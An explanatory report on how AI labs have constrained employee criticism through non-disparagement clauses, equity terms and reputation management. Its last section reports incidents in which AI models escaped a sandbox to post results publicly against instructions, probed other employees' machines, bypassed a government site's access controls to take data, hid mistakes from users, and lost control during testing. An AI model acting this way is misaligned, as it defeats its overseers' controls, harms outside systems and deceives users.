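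OpenAI also told former staff different things. It told some only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and others that it was releasing them from the clause. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR and used to work at OpenAI, commented under Scholl's post that the legal status of such an email was unclear, since the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides.

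OpenAI didn't disclose who held mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Mowshowitz guessed that senior former employees such as Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, might have negotiated them. If so, OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements would cover some of the people best placed to criticize it.

The May statement also did not mention tender offers. When Vox asked about them, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That left unclear whether former employees who refused to sign or who criticized the company could also sell.

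### Stating publicly whether one is bound

Scholl and a co-author proposed a way around the concealment clause, borrowed from companies that receive secret government demands for customer data. Such a company may be forbidden to reveal a demand, so it posts a notice in advance that it has never received one, and removes the notice if that stops being true. Readers who see that the notice is gone can infer that the company may have received a demand. The notice is called a *warrant canary*, after the canaries that miners carried to detect gas.

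*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked former staff to say publicly if they were not bound by a non-disparagement agreement, and kept a list of the answers. If two of three former colleagues say they are free, the third one's silence becomes more noticeable without anyone breaking a contract. The post focused especially on people who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, because it is hard to trust evaluators who may be forbidden to criticize a company they are evaluating.

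The appeal partly worked. Three people in such roles reported that they had never signed, Barnes reported being released, and all four were removed from the post's list of concerns. Readers of *OpenAI Fallout* suggested a version that would work for any employer, in which people state that they have signed no agreement they can't mention, date the statement, and renew it at least once a year.

Silence is weak evidence that a former employee is bound by an agreement. One former employee explained in the comments that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism without clearly allowing people to mention the ban, so they had asked human resources for permission to speak. A less persistent person would have stayed quiet and appeared to be bound. Other people don't read LessWrong or don't want to be drawn into an argument about a former employer. A future contract could also be designed to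 defeat canaries by requiring people to deny that they had signed it, although a court might well refuse to enforce a promise to lie.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 lawyers for unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, to investigate the agreements. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* sets out the law firm's four main allegations:

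- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The complaint rested mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, published in eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report. The rule also covers private companies, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, so it applied to OpenAI.

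The SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17 without showing that a clause silenced anyone. In 2015 it penalized the engineering company KBR over its confidentiality statements even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements with clients. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities law. The engineer with the logging problem could use it if the lab had misled investors about its monitoring. It wouldn't protect a warning to the press, or a report about a danger that involved no deception of investors.

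In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, the number of requests OpenAI had received from employees to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy that expressly allows staff to report to agencies such as the SEC, and said it had long had the policy internally.

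Nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements, according to AIWI. The SEC doesn't normally announce investigations, so it may have opened one and dropped it. Its enforcement has slowed under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026) counts 67 actions in the six months to March 2026, against 201 in the same period a year earlier. The slowdown can't fully explain the lack of any disclosed action, because the complaint arrived more than six months before the previous chairman, Gary Gensler, left office.

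The SEC still applies the rule. In May 2026 it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, its first such case since January 2025, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). About 148 departing employees had signed agreements giving up their right to whistleblower awards, which is also one of the allegations against OpenAI. Foot Locker's wording was milder, since the clause quoted in the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) expressly allowed people to file charges and take part in investigations. The SEC imposed a penalty even though it knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the clause.

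That penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. If the SEC fined OpenAI at the same rate for 500 agreements, the total would be $500,000, roughly a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. J.P. Morgan's fine shows that the SEC can ask for far more, but the $1,000 rate in the latest case would hardly deter a frontier lab.

People have used the rule against a lab, but with no visible resistance or consequence. OpenAI had already changed its paperwork in May, after the press coverage and well before the letter to the SEC.

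### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had used similar clauses. In July 2024, after LessWrong users began discussing them, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the site that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1, two weeks after Vox's first story about OpenAI. Anthropic also promised not to enforce existing terms against people raising safety concerns.

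McCandlish said that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never tied the clause to vested equity. This fits the account of Neel Nanda, who worked there for six months and left in mid-2022. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirms signing a non-disparagement clause, and agreeing to keep it secret, in exchange for a cash payment. Nanda says this involved no threat to earlier pay, but Nanda had no equity to lose. Once the discussion started, Nanda asked for a release, and Anthropic lifted both the clause and the duty to hide it.

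The concealment is harder to defend than the clause itself. McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but Nanda's agreement required him to keep it secret. McCandlish later said that everyone was now free to reveal that they had signed, and that Anthropic would keep honoring its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements. This left former staff freer than OpenAI's emails had, because it openly lifted the ban on mentioning the agreement for everyone at once. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, acted only after the practice at OpenAI was exposed, and told the public only when people asked.

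### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company. Meta went to arbitration, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company.

In September 2025 the British member of parliament Louise Haigh accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" Wynn-Williams. Haigh said Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach of the order. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, records both positions as of late 2025.

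The memoir was about Facebook, but Meta is also a frontier lab, and anyone leaving its AI teams can see what happened. An arbitrator can decide whether someone broke a non-disparagement agreement without deciding whether the criticism was true. In a defamation suit, Meta would have had to argue that point in open court.

US labor law offers some protection against these agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which protects employees' right to organize, ruled against severance agreements that imposed broad non-disparagement and secrecy terms on ordinary employees. The board later found some of Meta's clauses unlawful, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the protection is meant for people discussing their working conditions and doesn't cover managers. A former policy director would get little help from it, and a researcher warning the public about a model might not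 either.

### What the labs' terms are in 2026

None of the big labs lets outsiders see all of its current exit agreements, so the account below relies mostly on the labs' own statements.

| Lab | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024, and its policy allows reports to government agencies | The wording of the current papers, and who still has a mutual agreement |
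| Anthropic | It has been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since June 2024, and past signers may say that they signed | How many mutual agreements remain |
| Google DeepMind | Google has made some public commitment that its agreements don't block safety reports | Whether its exit agreements restrict criticism |
| Meta | It enforced a former executive's clause in 2025 and has published no exception for safety concerns | What it now asks departing AI staff to sign |
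| xAI | It has published no exception for safety concerns | Almost everything else, including whether SpaceX changed the terms after buying it |

One indicator in the January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, as AIWI summarizes it, is whether a company has said explicitly that its NDAs and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies zero. A zero means that the company has disclosed no such protection. Its contracts might still contain one, but an employee considering whether to speak would have to read them to find out, perhaps with a lawyer. A 10 rewards a public statement and doesn't show that every contract matches it.

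Direct evidence about Google is limited to one comment under Scholl's post, in which a former OpenAI employee said their only such restriction with Alphabet, Google's parent, was a time-limited ban on soliciting. The comment describes one person's contract from before mid-2024.

### Are these clauses ordinary, and did people consent?

Much of what the labs did is normal. A lawyer told Fortune that non-disparagement is "a very, very standard clause" and that every release agreement they had seen contained one. Usually, a company offers severance pay, which it often doesn't owe, in exchange for the employee's agreement to leave quietly. An employee who prefers to speak publicly can decline the money. Companies have a reasonable motive, since they can't easily answer a former employee's account of a dispute without creating legal trouble for themselves. The employee may also welcome a mutual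 clause, which stops the company from disparaging them to their next employer.

This is a decent defense of what Anthropic offered Nanda, apart from the secrecy, but not of OpenAI's agreements, which offered people nothing they hadn't already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity is "egregious and unusual". Another lawyer contacted Mowshowitz to argue that OpenAI's practice was mostly standard and that people who sign without legal advice have themselves to blame. Even that lawyer objected to the seven-day deadline and thought 21 days was more usual, which leaves time to find someone to read the document.

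Even when the money is new and the deadline generous, the agreement also harms outsiders who would have learned something from the employee and who never consented to it. This hardly matters at most companies, but at a frontier lab the former employee may be one of a few dozen people able to judge whether the company's published safety claims are sound. Nanda, who was paid and under no threat, wrote that "in hindsight I undervalued my ability to speak freely".

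The clauses may have had little practical effect. Barnes couldn't recall ever being influenced in a decision by fear of financial penalties, had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed, and later learned from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Suing someone over a fair safety criticism would also have been terrible publicity for OpenAI.

But the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the suit would probably fail, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. They support a federal bill that would stop contracts from waiving whistleblower rights, because OpenAI's promise not to enforce its terms left other labs free to propose similar ones. Barnes said that having signed probably did matter a bit, because of wanting to be known for keeping agreements so that labs would trust METR with confidential information.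 If that is common, the clauses most constrain conscientious people, including the evaluators whose candor outsiders most need.

Barnes thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements held back more criticism than non-disparagement clauses did, because confidentiality covers anything a person saw inside a lab. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic dropped every non-disparagement clause, an engineer still couldn't mention an internal log. Labs can also discourage criticism informally, by losing interest in working with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts.

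Labs have good reason to protect their weights and training methods, so abolishing NDAs isn't the solution. Barnes favored an idea from Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, that would avoid the problem for a few important public claims. A lab would mark these claims as "underlined", and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that the lab would have to display beside them. Barnes thought this would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability until particular safeguards are in place, because staff would be the first to know if the company had broken such a promise.

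## Equity, loyalty and the cost of dissent

An employee whose contract allows criticism can still lose a lot of money by speaking out, because labs pay staff partly in shares, most of which they hand over later. The amount at risk depends on how many shares the employee has already earned and sold, and on how much control the company keeps over the rest.

### How labs pay staff in shares

A company grants an employee shares, or options to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. The grant then *vests*, meaning the employee earns it gradually by staying, commonly over about four years. At Anthropic, nothing vests for the first six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anyone who quits or loses their job normally forfeits whatever hasn't vested.

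According to the Reuters report *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* in The Business Times, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion depended on people staying. That averages almost $9 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees, but the distribution is very uneven. Options granted up to 2023 cost an average of 52 cents a share to exercise, and the company listed at $83. More than four in five of the staff joined after 2024 and paid much more.

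Staff at a private company may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any, as Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity*, and tender offers let them raise the cash. By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight tender offers, paying employees more than $9 billion in total, and it then held another worth about $7 billion. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that OpenAI bought the shares itself in the latest sale instead of bringing in outside investors. A company that buys back shares this way sets the date and rules of the sale and is the only buyer.

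OpenAI's equity rules used to penalize people for leaving. In at least two early tenders, current employees could sell up to $10 million of shares and former employees only $2 million, according to a CNBC report that Newsio republished. Former staff usually had to wait months longer to sell, and OpenAI excluded those who had joined a competitor. Its documents also let it buy back shares at "fair market value" whenever it chose, so former employees could lose all future gains. In June 2024, a month after the uproar over its threat to cancel vested equity, OpenAI ended the exclusion and promised not to enforce the buyback clause, Newsio (2024) reported.

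When SoftBank bought staff shares in late 2024, only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell, according to Fortune (2024).

### What a stock market listing changes

Once a company goes public, anyone can buy its shares, so it no longer decides which former employees can sell theirs. But staff can't sell everything at once. Anthropic let its staff sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35 percent after it publishes its results early in 2027.

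After that, most employees must use a *10b5-1 plan*, named after an SEC rule, in which the seller fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many employees will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior executives. Anthropic's policy reduces the risk of insider trading, which lets managers speak more openly to staff about sensitive business, but an employee who learns something alarming can't quickly sell their shares and then speak out publicly.

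OpenAI's staff still depend on tender offers until their own company lists.

### What speaking out could cost

Suppose the engineer who found the logging fault holds $3 million of vested shares and $2 million of unvested ones, and believes there is a 20 percent chance that the lab will dismiss anyone who goes public. These figures are invented, but they're modest by the standards of the big labs. The expected loss is

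*p* × (*U* + *c* × *V*)

where *p* is the chance of dismissal, *U* the unvested shares, *V* the vested but unsold shares, and *c* the fraction of the vested shares' value that the engineer loses on dismissal.

| Situation | *c* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private lab that can cancel the vested shares of people it dismisses | 1 | 0.2 × ($2m + $3m) = $1,000,000 |
| Private lab that lets former staff sell, but only in occasional tenders | 0.2 | 0.2 × ($2m + $0.6m) = $520,000 |
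| Listed lab, once staff can sell freely | 0 | 0.2 × $2m = $400,000 |

The first row matches the powers in OpenAI's incorporation documents as of 2023. In the second row, *c* is a guess at how much less a share is worth to someone who must wait an unknown time to sell it.

A listing protects vested shares but not unvested ones, so it helps a long-serving engineer much more than a new one. Someone with all $5 million unvested has an expected loss of $1 million in every row.

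A public listing also adds a cost. If the engineer's warning pushed the share price down by 5 percent, the roughly $4.6 million in shares the engineer could expect to keep would lose $230,000 in value. The total cost would then be $630,000, more than in the second row. A private company's valuation could fall too, but investors set it only every few months, and the warning might no longer affect it by then.

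Quitting first costs even more, because the engineer is certain to lose the whole $2 million. A rival lab might replace the lost shares to attract a good engineer, but perhaps not one who had just embarrassed a previous employer.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the classic account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organization that is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave. Hirschman thought this could be useful, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the organization's best critics. But managers listen more to critics who might leave, so complaints have less effect when an organization makes leaving very expensive.

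Employees who leave give up their unvested shares, which makes leaving expensive, and OpenAI's old limits on selling shares added to the cost. Its exit agreement also barred people from criticizing the company after they left.

Employees who raise concerns inside a lab can be ignored. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Resigning quietly doesn't inform outsiders either, since they can't tell it from a move to a better job. People who want to warn the public have to resign and say why.

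Hirschman also described a trap for loyal people. If an organization does something that harms everyone, a member who leaves still suffers the harm and may fear it will get worse without them. So the worse things get, the stronger the case for staying seems. Hirschman applied this to American officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War but didn't resign. A researcher who stays at a lab because a less careful person would take the job is reasoning the same way. That reasoning is sometimes right, but it can justify staying almost regardless of what the lab does.

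### November 2023: the OpenAI board removes Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff overruled their board by threatening to leave. The nonprofit board's six members at the time were Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat, and neither investors nor employees had a vote on who ran the company.

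On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors gave staff almost no detail. Nearly two years later, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He also testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

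Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear to replace Murati. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday, staff published a letter saying they might join them unless the whole board resigned and both men were reinstated. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

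A sale of employees' shares was pending throughout. The investment firm Thrive Capital was to lead the purchase, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Investors were unlikely to pay that price if the staff left.

Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. The share sale went ahead, and employees got an extra month to decide whether to sell, according to HR Katha's *No change in OpenAI's tender offer plan for employees* (2023). The sale closed in February 2024, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported.

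The board used its formal authority to remove Altman, but the company resisted and the decision lasted less than five days. The directors did win some concessions, as Altman lost his board seat until March 2024 and accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but his conduct hadn't required his removal and the board hadn't acted over concerns about product safety. Toner gave a different account in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor replied by pointing to the investigation.

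The directors could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for the next one. Microsoft had the money and computers to employ the whole company, so the employees' threat to leave was believable. The board also made things worse by staying silent. If the directors had shown staff Sutskever's memo on the first day, some might have refused to sign, though perhaps not enough to change the result.

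Anthropic's trustees, who choose most of its directors, could face a similar problem. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of share that can vote on limited matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff could help overrule the trustees by voting, without threatening to quit as OpenAI's staff did.

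### Money, mission or colleagues?

OpenAI's staff had an obvious financial reason to want Altman back, and the planned share sale at an $86 billion valuation made it urgent. But money can't easily explain all the signatures. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size that year, so many signers had joined only months earlier and had few or no vested shares, though they could still hope to be rich later. Microsoft had also said it would match employees' pay, which made the threat to leave less risky, but Microsoft's shares were unlikely to triple in a year.

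Many employees also believed in their work. They wrote in the letter that the board had jeopardized the company's mission, and someone who thought OpenAI was the best hope for safe AI could sincerely see its collapse as a disaster. The directors had given them no evidence to the contrary.

Attachment to colleagues and fear of standing out probably mattered too. Signatures piled up within hours, and anyone who held out would have been one of a few dozen people everyone else could identify. Business Insider later quoted employees who said that colleagues had felt pressure to sign and that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft.

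Almost everyone signed the letter, so it can't show which motive was strongest. Separating the motives would require comparing people who held the same beliefs but different amounts of equity, and nobody has published such a comparison.

The motives also reinforce one another. In October 2025 OpenAI allowed staff to sell up to $10.3 billion of shares, but they sold only about two-thirds of that. According to Newsio (2025), a person briefed on internal discussions said the company saw this as a vote of confidence. That is a flattering interpretation, and some employees may have wanted to defer taxes. But if it's right, employees who believe in the company keep more of its shares, and then have more to lose if they change their minds.

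### The 2026 staff statement

Employees can also act together without defending their employer's chief executive. On July 28, 2026, staff from several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

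The count later reached 1,386. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Jasmine Wang, a signatory and one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, offered a "guesstimate" that this was roughly 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. That implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, which is plausible given that Anthropic alone employs more than 5,000.

The statement is good evidence that owning shares doesn't stop lab employees from publicly admitting that their work may be dangerous, since many signatories had large holdings in companies whose value depends on rapid progress. It is much weaker evidence of dissent, because the bosses signed too, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*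 (2026). The signatories asked governments to act and required nothing of any one lab, so an employee risked little by signing.

Some ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini subscribers see the statement more as collusion than as dissent. In September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as Musk's AI business is now called), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down in breach of antitrust law. They cited the statement, which senior employees had signed, as an early sign of coordination, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

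The executives whom staff expected to keep working for supported both the 2023 and 2026 mass letters. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than they would be if those executives had objected.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon took a bigger personal risk. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On September 7, 2026, he announced his resignation on X and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This is the trap Hirschman described, applied to a whole company instead of a worried official.

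Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the common suspicion that talk of doom is a form of advertising. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which he also criticized, so he had other wealth when he left. That stake is probably evidence of his sincerity, since a slowdown is unlikely to raise OpenAI's value.

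He was warning about incentives more than any particular act. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it skip steps later. When he resigned, he shared his judgment but disclosed no hidden test results, and his confidentiality obligations would have made it hard to disclose any.

Two people still working at Anthropic then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Their statements suggest that Anthropic's staff can say alarming things about the whole industry, including their own company,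 without leaving. They don't show how the company would treat someone who published an embarrassing internal result.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Amodei soon published an essay urging the industry to slow down, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access, and on September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Lau and colleagues describe this sequence, but the order of events doesn't prove that Coxon caused any of them. Nolan reports that both companies had already taken steps to pause some training because their models had broken into outside systems, and more of these incidents came to light during September.

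### Does wealth make staff quieter or freer?

Savings make it easier for employees to speak out, while shares they haven't yet earned or can't yet sell make it harder, so the same pay package can have either effect at different times. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. Google's shares trade publicly, so the former Google researchers could sell them.

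Many OpenAI employees now have that freedom. More than 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in the October 2025 tender, an average of about $11 million each, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to Circlo. Few people with $11 million need to fear losing a job, yet only a handful have criticized the company publicly. Many presumably agree with what it is doing. Others may think they can do more from inside, or may have confidential information they can't lawfully discuss.

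Two of the best-known dissenters spoke before they were financially secure or gave up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI equity, and Coxon could have waited two months before speaking out. Their cases show that equity doesn't silence everyone, but not how many people it does silence, because outsiders never hear from those who weighed the money and kept quiet.

By the middle of 2027, Anthropic's staff will have been able to sell up to 45 percent of their shares, which offers a rough test of whether unsold shares keep employees quiet. If they do, more staff should start to criticize the company or resign publicly after selling. If hardly any do, then belief in the mission, loyalty to colleagues and confidentiality agreements are probably the stronger restraints. The test is rough because a bad incident or a falling share price could also drive people out.

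## How companies manage their reputation for safety

When staff keep quiet, outsiders learn about a lab's safety mostly from the lab itself. Some of what they hear is honest, and a lab may even volunteer facts that embarrass it. But it can also choose which true reports to publish, make promises that nobody outside can check, or make life difficult for its critics. These practices deserve different responses, though people often lump them together as public relations. A lab should get credit for volunteering embarrassing facts, but a court may have to step in if it harasses a critic.

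### A candid report about a misaligned model

In July 2026 OpenAI described problems with the unreleased model that had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had trained it to work alone for very long periods without giving up. In one test, the model's instructions were to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's rules required posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules. Its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it, blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a way out and then posted the results on GitHub.

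OpenAI stopped using the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then brought it back. The company also listed some cases the new monitoring had missed. In one, the model connected to other computers assigned to its user and tried to reach some belonging to other employees, "without a good reason", as OpenAI put it. The company judged the missed cases low in severity.

A disclosure can reasonably be called sincere if the company loses something by making it, gives enough detail for others to learn from, and acts before anyone forces it to. The July report does well on all three. Mowshowitz, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, praised its candor but objected that the new safeguards caught the model's attempts without removing whatever caused them. Dean Ball, speaking for OpenAI, said the answer was "neither alarmism nor complacency" but careful measurement, monitoring and transparency.

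Mowshowitz also writes that OpenAI did not post the report on its official social media account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype.

### Nineteen reports and more than 80 losses of control

OpenAI was less forthcoming about another episode that spring. Its agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost dormant for a decade. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on September 4. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. The company said the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled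 behavior it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

The new rules came out on September 16 and are voluntary. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how they work:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review.
2. If the case is ready to disclose, OpenAI publishes it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12.
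3. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organizations, take longer.
4. An employee who thinks the reviewers wrongly rejected a case can appeal to senior leadership.

When choosing which cases to report, OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behavior and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This makes sense for researchers, who learn little from repeated examples of the same fault, but anyone who wants to know how often OpenAI loses control of its models needs those examples as well.

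By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI didn't name the website.

A month later California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public about safety. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state said OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control over its agents in the course of testing. It is tempting to subtract 19 from 80 and conclude that OpenAI hid 61 incidents, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Two other figures are also in circulation:

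| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | OpenAI's disclosure page, October 16 | Cases of misbehavior that OpenAI chose to write up |
| 27 | California's complaint, November 16 | Loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had made public by then |
| More than 80 | What OpenAI told the state, according to the complaint | Losses of control during testing |
| More than 100 | OpenAI, around October 1 | Outside organizations it had told about unauthorized access |

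A single published case can cover several events. One case, for example, covers models that uploaded files to public websites in both October and January. Other cases, including one about a model that hid mistakes from users, might not count as a loss of control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the state's figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The last figure, which Geo News (2026) reported, counts organizations, and one runaway agent can reach many of them.

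California's comparison of 27 published incidents with more than 80 is fairer because both figures count losses of control and date from about the same time. It suggests that OpenAI had left more than 50 incidents unpublished. These could be repeats of known behavior, cases still under investigation, or incidents the company preferred not to discuss. The state says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

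OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand it. The full statement, published in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI had at least warned in September that its reports weren't comprehensive and shouldn't be used to judge how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by listing every incident on its own line, with a date and a severity rating, and saving the long reports for the novel ones.

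Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into outside systems, and no regulator has published a total number of such incidents for any of these companies. Without those totals, outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's worse record comes from weaker control and how much from closer scrutiny.

### The September pledges

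On September 12, 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He did not propose halting training. Under his plan, as summarized in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each lab would first give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would finally seek a global agreement.

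Altman agreed the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026): "Committing to having independent evaluators with employee-like access is a great idea ..." Lau and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment.

The promise about evaluators is fairly easy to check, because it depends on whether they have desks and logins. The promise to slow down is much harder to check, because an outsider would have to know how fast the lab would otherwise have gone. Amodei also wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so rapid progress at Anthropic wouldn't show that the company had broken its promise.

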